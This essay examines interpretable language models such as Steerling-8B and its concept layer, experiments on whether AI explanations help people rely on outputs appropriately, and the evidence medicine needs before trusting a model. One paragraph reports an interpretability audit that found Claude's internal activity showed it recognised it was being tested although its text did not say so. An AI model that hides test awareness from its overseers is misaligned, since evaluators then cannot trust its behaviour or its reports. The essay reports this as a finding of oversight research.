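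Madsen, Ismail and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output | A concept layer just before the final scores |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Final scores that are sums of concept contributions |
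| Validity | The change is of a kind that occurred in training | Training with masked words and added concepts |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately covers what its quantity encodes | Training text with concept labels |
| Coverage | The explained quantities account for at least a stated share of the output | Training that shrinks the unexplained remainder |

The first three conditions concern the numbers, and the last two concern their meaning. Suppose a unit named "sports" also encodes gender. Changing it could still have exactly the predicted effect, which would satisfy agreement, but the unit would fail on interpretation because its name is incomplete. The researchers limit their guarantee to specified questions about the output and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

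### How the concept layer splits a score

In an ordinary transformer, the last list of numbers for a token, *h*, goes straight to the step that scores every token in the vocabulary. Steerling first rewrites the list as a sum:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is the contribution of 33,732 named concepts, *u* is the contribution of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. Each concept has a learned direction, which the model multiplies by the concept's current strength. In the later stages of training, the model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones for each token.

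The final step is linear, so the score of any candidate token *y* splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = *k* · *W_y* + *u* · *W_y* + ε · *W_y*

*W_y* is the list of weights for that token. With invented numbers, the score for "goal" might consist of these parts:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "football" (strength 0.8 × effect 4) | 3.2 |
| "contract law" (strength 0.1 × effect −2) | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.6 |
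| Remainder | 0.4 |
| Total score | 5.0 |

If we set "football" to zero and hold the other parts fixed, the score falls by exactly 3.2. LIME would have to estimate this change from samples.

The parts add up exactly to *h* because ε is whatever remains after subtracting *k* and *u* from *h*. This would be true even if the directions were random. The split therefore satisfies the agreement condition for changes in this layer, but separate evidence is needed to show that the names are accurate.

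### A library of 33,000 concepts

Earlier concept sets for text often covered a single task, such as labelling sentiment or news topics. Guide Labs built a much broader library, called Atlas, in four steps:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each one, which produced 14 million different tags.
2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together, and discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups.
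3. A language model named the remaining groups, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
4. They trained a smaller model to assign concepts to passages and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

The labels mark a concept as present somewhere in a passage without identifying the words that express it. Steerling's training therefore uses the probability that at least one token expresses the concept:

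P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *kₙ*)

Each *k* is the concept's strength at one token. With strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

The labels are also noisy. A language model judge rated the assigned concepts 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

Guide Labs tested the names on people in two stages. First, nine annotators received lists of words unusually common in passages with a given concept, and wrote their own name for each list. Across 100 concepts, they said the list had a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their responses and called it incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names other annotators had written averaged 3.50. Names of related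 but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

This shows that a language model can name a group of words at least as well as these annotators could, but not that the matching unit in Steerling encodes the named idea. To test that, the researchers took the tokens each concept's direction favours most and asked Mistral Small how well they fit the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. Mistral Small had also named the concepts, so any misunderstanding of a concept could affect both steps.

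### How much of a prediction passes through named concepts?

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give 87.6 per cent for the later base model and 89.3 per cent for the version trained to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts:

share = (|*k* · *W_y*| + |*u* · *W_y*|) / (|*k* · *W_y*| + |*u* · *W_y*| + |ε · *W_y*|)

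If the named part contributes 7, the unnamed part 1 and the remainder 1, the share is 8/9, or 89 per cent. The share is the same if the named part contributes 1 and the unnamed part 7. The published percentages are therefore compatible with named concepts contributing most of a prediction or very little of it. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 concepts that the model formed on its own. People can name such concepts only after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

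The share also ignores the signs of the contributions. If the two concept parts are 10 and −9 and the remainder is 1, the score is 2 and half of it comes from the remainder, but the formula attributes 19/20, or 95 per cent, to the concepts.

Steerling keeps the remainder because removing it from a smaller model reduced accuracy. Without it, the concepts accounted for 100 per cent of every score by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation from four options, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36.

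### What the constraints cost

Guide Labs trained ordinary left-to-right models and masked-word models in many sizes, with and without the concept layer, and fitted curves showing how performance changed with computing power. They describe the performance lost by adding the layer as a small offset that stays constant with scale. All four of their interpretability measures improved with more computing power in both kinds of model.

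The concept library stays the same size as the model grows, which is one reason for optimism. The concept layer held about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling. The researchers expect it to hold under 1 per cent in the largest current models.

The evidence for a fixed penalty covers a limited range of computation. The target budgets for the small concept models run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range, although Guide Labs describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models. The fitted curve predicted a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, but it tests the forecast for models with concepts, not the difference between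 models with and without them. Guide Labs also notes that the oversized concept layer held back the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

On seven standard tests, Steerling's base model had these average scores alongside other small models:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
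| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |

Steerling's average is about 11 per cent below the other models' average of 57.8, close to the researchers' figure of roughly 10 per cent. The other models' developers used about 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models' scores vary widely, and Steerling is nearly 16 points behind OLMo 2. The gap is also larger after instruction training. Steerling then averages 33.6 on six tests, about 26 per cent below the average of 45.4 for five similar models.

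These comparisons can't isolate the effect of interpretable design on performance, because the models also differ in training data and computing power. A fairer test would compare Steerling with a model that has the same data, size and training but no concept layer. All the models in the table are also small and well behind the best current systems, so the results don't show how much the constraints would reduce performance in systems at that level.

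### Steering the model with a concept

Guide Labs can make Steerling write more about a concept by adding the concept's direction to the transformer's activations. They do this in the layers below the concept layer, where the exact split of scores doesn't apply.

At first, the method failed on less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers blamed the lack of such additions in training, so they included some in a later stage. The score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, then rose from 1.020 to 1.148. That is about the same as the 1.156 the earlier version scored when the prompt simply described the concept.

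*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution about directions in general. In ordinary language models, one direction could steer the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Adding together two directions that worked for separate tasks could also produce a direction for an unrelated task. Steerling's concept layer is designed so that doubling a concept's strength doubles its contribution, but the layers below it are not.

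### What stays opaque

The concept layer can show that the concept "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the 32 transformer layers below it arrived at "football". To measure the influence of individual words, Steerling uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' definition of a word's importance as the change in the score when a mask replaces the word. The two measures can even differ in sign, as they do for "bad" in "not bad". Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on mixtures of a word's embedding and the mask's embedding, but training used only one or the other at each position.

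A third tool finds training passages that resemble the output. The researchers present the results as evidence of similarity and not of influence.

Most of the named concepts are topics, which limits what they can explain. If a model answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, a concept such as "arithmetic" might contribute a lot to the score for 95 but would explain little about why the answer wasn't 94. Circuit tracing found the steps behind that answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a list of topics would not show.

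Hidden information also remains a risk. During training, the researchers often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the labels, which left less room for extra information, and they penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. But the measure of overlap rose from 1.546 to 2.863 after instruction training, so the separation was weaker in the version meant for users.

Leading developers still rely on explanations of finished models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One model turns Claude's internal numbers into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. The tool found cases in which Claude's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although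 its text didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Rudin sees a commercial obstacle to interpretable models, because companies that charge for predictions could lose their profits if a simple public model worked as well. This applies more to risk scores than to language models. A competitor could easily copy a list of three rules, but one that knew the names of Steerling's concepts would still have to pay to train the model.

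## Do explanations help people trust AI when they should

People who see SHAP scores, a chain of thought or Steerling's named concepts still have to decide whether to accept the model's output. Developers often hope that an explanation will increase trust, and it often does make people accept more of the output, but they may also accept more of the model's mistakes.

### Trust and trustworthiness

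*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, which is something specific that a person expects of a model, such as labelling reviews correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can do what the contract requires. A person trusts the model if they believe it is trustworthy and accept the risk of being wrong. Because trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness is a property of the model, either can exist without the other.

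Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a loan officer trusts a credit-scoring model because its screens look professional. The officer would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same screens, so the trust is unwarranted even if the original model is good. Researchers could test this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The more their trust changes with the model, the more of it was warranted.

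An explanation can produce warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two labels and is right only half the time. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about certain kinds of cases, people can rely on it for those and ignore it for the rest. An explanation that leads people to distrust an incapable model is just as useful.

By this definition, trust requires risk. Someone paid to label beer reviews online usually loses only a few cents by accepting a wrong label, while a doctor or judge has much more at stake. DeYoung and colleagues tested word scores on ERASER, a collection of seven datasets. Jacovi and colleagues thought that only two or three of these involved enough effort and risk for a study of trust. Instead of trust, most experiments measure reliance, which is whether people go along with the output.

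### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a model labels 100 complaints as urgent or not urgent and gets 60 right. A clerk makes the final decision, first with the labels alone and then with explanations:

| The clerk sees | Right labels accepted (of 60) | Wrong labels accepted (of 40) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
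|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 42 | 16 | 42 + 24 = 66 |
| Label and explanation | 48 | 22 | 48 + 18 = 66 |

The clerk now accepts 70 labels instead of 58, and would probably report more trust in a survey, but the decisions are no better. With two possible labels, the change in accuracy is

*p* × (rise in acceptance of right outputs) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong outputs)

where *p* is the share of outputs that are right. Acceptance rose by 10 percentage points for right labels and 15 for wrong ones, so the change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0.

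If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise the clerk's accuracy from 69 to 76.5 per cent. The explanations would seem to have helped, although the clerk would be no better at spotting errors and could have reached 90 per cent by accepting every label.

Several earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in nearly all of them the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent.

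### Highlighted words and experts' arguments

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged 50 reviews, of beer or of books, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short argument written by an expert for the LSAT.

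On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the predicted label. Adding LIME's highlights made no significant difference on this task or the others. Replacing them with an expert's highlights did not help significantly either.

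On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less there because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

The researchers also tried adding a counter-argument whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with these recommendations less often, but they still had to find the right answer after rejecting one, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

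People can also find highlighted words convincing when the words were chosen at random. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten labelled reviews and asked whether the highlighted words strongly supported each label. Five reviews had the words with the highest gradient scores highlighted, and the other five had random words highlighted, excluding the highest-scoring ones. On average, people accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations and 2.59 of the five random ones.

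Rahimi and Jain conclude that the real highlights help users see which features matter most. But the participants couldn't know what the model had used, so their answers measure only plausibility. Rahimi and Jain also treated the labels as correct and had no group without highlights, so their experiment can't show whether highlights make people accept wrong labels.

### What 106 experiments found on average

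*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results are spread. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

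Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

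They advise researchers to put less emphasis on explanations. This advice goes further than the evidence supports, because the analysis compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and models. An average effect near zero could result from explanations helping in some tasks and doing harm in others.

### Explanations that language models write

Chat systems usually give reasons along with an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of these reasons on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional system called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers appeared either alone or with an explanation written by ChatGPT, links to sources, or both. The last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right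 and wrong answers.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

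Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations raised the average rating to about the same level for right answers (from 2.58 to 5.52) and wrong ones (from 2.81 to 5.51). The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Making explanations more persuasive doesn't necessarily make people rely more on AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from short records whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Neutral explanations increased reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone, but extremely persuasive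 ones did not, although the researchers had predicted that reliance would rise with persuasiveness.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain this result.

Arguments on both sides may work better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

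| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than 4 percentage points. Only the two-sided explanation clearly lowered it in this sample. With 25 people in each condition, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

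The results were clearer on what people thought they had learned. In 83.0 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are well behind the best models of late 2026, but Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect much the same results. As models become more accurate and *p* approaches 1, accepting every answer does less harm on average, but the remaining errors do not become any easier to spot.

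### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can reduce reliance on wrong outputs when they make checking much easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a line marking the AI's route, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

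In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions (overreliance) about as often with the line marking the AI's route as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, the line clearly reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking a marked route is much faster. Giving the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze, was no better than giving the suggestion alone. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

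The payment also mattered. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A marked route to the exit helps because people can use it to check the answer, and it would work equally well if the AI had found the exit by a different method. Sources can help in the same way without revealing anything about the model's computation. Neither kind of explanation has to be faithful to be useful. Even with a faithful saliency map, people still have to read the review to find out whether the label is right.

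The largest gain from written explanations comes from another task that people can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. They scored 48.5 per cent with its prediction alone and 72.5 per cent with explanations written by a language model, which was above the model's own score. With explanations, they accepted more correct predictions and recovered from more wrong ones.

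The model's explanations must have helped for some reason besides being checkable. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers could compare each step of the model's or the experts' explanations with the text, yet the experts' explanations raised accuracy only to 55.5 per cent.

Developers can also optimize explanations to improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the text alone. The researchers trained a simulator on real people's decisions and used it to improve explanations, which raised accuracy to 63.8 per cent. With five other kinds of explanation, accuracy was between 51.2 and 55.2 per cent.

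A simulator trained on a language model's decisions gave only 55.2 per cent. A language model used in place of a human participant had scored 76.4 per cent with the untrained explanations, while real people did little better than chance. Developers who test explanations on another model could therefore greatly overestimate how much those explanations help people.

### Why explanations so often fail

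Perhaps people don't engage with explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Among those who had seen explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, but only 5 per cent said they had used them to check the model's reasoning, while 9 per cent had used them to read faster. The effect of the 50-cent bonus also suggests that effort matters.

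But many of these experiments found that people accepted more of the AI's predictions when they saw explanations, which wouldn't happen if they ignored explanations altogether. Some people seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to agree. Making them think harder only partly helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that used "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they saw an explanation. This reduced acceptance of wrong predictions, but also of right ones.

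People may instead be persuaded by fluent text. The equal ratings for right and wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment support this, as does the popularity of DeepSeek-V3's arguments about another model's answers. But LIME's highlights aren't fluent text, and they also made people more likely to accept wrong labels on beer reviews. If fluency were the cause, the extremely persuasive texts that Marusich and colleagues tested should have had the strongest effect, but they didn't.

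The effort of checking explains more of the results, including why the marked route helped only in large mazes and why written directions did not help. It also fits the results when Theta contradicted itself. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3 per cent when it did not. However, only three explanations had contradictions, and they were about different questions from the rest, so the questions may explain part of the gap.

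Making answers quick to check isn't always enough, since most people didn't click on the sources even though that takes only a moment. People also need to be able to recognise an error. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but few high school graduates can find the mistake in a long physics derivation.

### What developers use explanations for

Developers have a different problem from people who must accept or reject a single output. They can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it on the model, as with the horse classifier that relied on a watermark. A wrong explanation may waste their time, but it need not lead to a wrong decision about anyone.

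For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with explanations of language models in industry and universities. Several used them for debugging, for example to learn why a translation system had made an unexpected choice. One found it useful to see in an explanation which training examples were behind wrong decisions. The interviewees wanted explanations to be faithful as well as easy to understand.

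But most of them mainly wanted to justify outputs and gain the trust of users or clients. One data scientist described the purpose as "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". An explanation can reassure clients even if the model is unreliable.

SHAP and LIME were the most common methods among the 15 interviewees, 11 of whom considered the methods they used insufficient for their goals. They had trouble judging whether an explanation was good, because there was usually no correct one to compare it with. Some methods were too slow for use in a live system or impractical for large language models. An engineer without medical training might also not understand an explanation about a medical text. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, and only 15 of the more than 90 people the researchers contacted or heard of took part, so the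 figures are only a rough guide.

Technical knowledge doesn't protect developers from unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models despite understanding some of the mathematics. Developers can test an explanation before they act on it, but they still have to do so.

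## What evidence does medicine need before relying on a model?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read nurses' notes and flag the patients a doctor should see first. One note describes a 58-year-old woman with pneumonia and a history of asthma. The model rates her as not urgent, and the screen highlights the words "history of asthma".

If the highlight is faithful, those words affected the rating. A doctor would probably assume that they made her seem more urgent, since asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous. But if the map shows only the size of each score, the words may have made her seem less urgent. *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that heat maps show what a model "looks at" but not necessarily how it interprets the information. The highlight also doesn't show whether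 the rating is right, or whether the nurse left out something important, such as a low oxygen level.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat them at home. They tried several kinds of model on the records of past patients, and neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

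The pattern in the records was real. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that their risk is lower only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that followed the model's predictions might have sent them home without that treatment.

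The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting the network. The developers might have removed the asthma problem once they knew about it, but Caruana asks what other bad patterns the network contained that the rules had not revealed. The team decided the network was too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum of the inputs.

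In later work on pneumonia risk, Caruana used explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate learned function for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs:

risk score = *c* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart disease) + …

If *f*₂ lowers the score of patients with asthma, a doctor can see this and a developer can change it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that histories of chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. The unedited model would suit a health insurer predicting how many patients will die under existing care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

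The readable rule revealed the pattern, but recognising the danger took medical knowledge. A less familiar false pattern might have been mistaken for a discovery. The pneumonia records also had a separate field for asthma. A language model that reads nurses' notes has no single asthma term to inspect, because a note might say "no asthma" or "mother has asthma". Developers could instead delete "history of asthma" from several hundred notes and check whether the model's ratings change, but they would already have to suspect that asthma is a problem.

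### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

London (2019) and Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that tested performance matters more than explanations of individual cases. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. By the same reasoning, a hospital should test how many urgent patients the note-reading model misses and whether nurses miss fewer, since a convincing highlight can't show either.

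This argument gets stronger as models improve. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. If this advantage held for real patients, refusing to use such a system because nobody can fully explain it would mean many missed diagnoses.

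But simulated cases leave much untested. Each has a known answer, and the simulation supplies information that a doctor would have to get from a patient who may be confused or unable to speak. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show that a patient would recover sooner. Because the study compared the system with physicians, it can't show how well physicians would do when using the system or how often they would accept its mistakes.

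The comparison with drugs also depends on evidence that many models lack. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the others. According to Medical Device Network (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing, real-world conditions.

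### What a good test result leaves open

Validation shows how well a model performs only for the populations and conditions tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive care, but 15 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts a death rate of 5 in 100, and testing it on more of that hospital's records confirms this rate. If the hospital sends these patients home because of the prediction, 15 in 100 die, since the prediction was accurate only under intensive care. Testing the model on a second hospital's records wouldn't reveal the problem if doctors there also gave these patients intensive care.

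A test may also include too few patients from a small group to show how well the model works for them. A test on 2,000 notes may include only 20 patients with a rare disease. Even if the model rates all 20 correctly, its true error rate for such patients could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, therefore recommends asking whether researchers studied "patients like mine", and what happens when the model is wrong.

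People who favour validation can accept all this and ask for better tests. Explanations have the same problem, because a method that gives faithful highlights for common cases may fail on unusual ones.

### Clinicians who could see what was wrong

Explanations might still help if they let clinicians catch errors that the tests missed. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the results for 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some with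 predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw a heat map showing which areas of the chest X-ray each prediction was based on.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction. The last figure in the table comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

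| What clinicians saw | Change from about 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction and heat map | about −9 points |

The heat maps did not stop the biased models from misleading clinicians. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation shows, which here meant realising that the highlighted bone was irrelevant.

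On these figures, predictions without heat maps would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of the predictions were biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third. This improvement is uncertain because the differences between the groups with and without heat maps are small.

Highlighted words may be easier to understand than a highlighted patch of an X-ray, since a clinician can immediately read "aged 84". But when Bansal and colleagues highlighted words in beer reviews, people did not get better at rejecting wrong labels.

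Other medical studies give little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might reflect the extra time the surgeons had spent on the scans, because the saliency map always came last.

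*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but the researchers showed only correct advice, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice.

### Explanations of medical text

Researchers have rarely tested the explanations they produce for medical language models. Huang and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2022 that used explainable or interpretable deep learning on medical text. Thirty-seven explained single outputs, and only five tried to explain how a model works as a whole. In one typical study, a network used doctors' requests for brain scans to predict whether each scan would show an abnormality, and LIME identified the keywords behind each prediction.

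Only three of the 42 studies evaluated their explanations. One relied on the developers' judgement, one asked clinicians and one devised a numerical index. Thirty-two used private data and five released their code, so other researchers would struggle to check most of the studies. Attention weights were the most common explanation method, used in 11 studies. The review classifies them as inherently interpretable but notes that researchers dispute whether they reflect what drives a model's output.

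These figures describe research papers, not what hospitals use. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but that none uses generative AI, according to a US health department spokesperson. What counts as using generative AI is not entirely clear, however. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation around a fixed protocol. People can read the protocol in such a design, even though the language model remains opaque.

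### When clinicians must be able to review the basis

US law gives developers a reason to show clinicians what a recommendation is based on. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. In guidance issued on 29 January, the latest version, FDA (2026) explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
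2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

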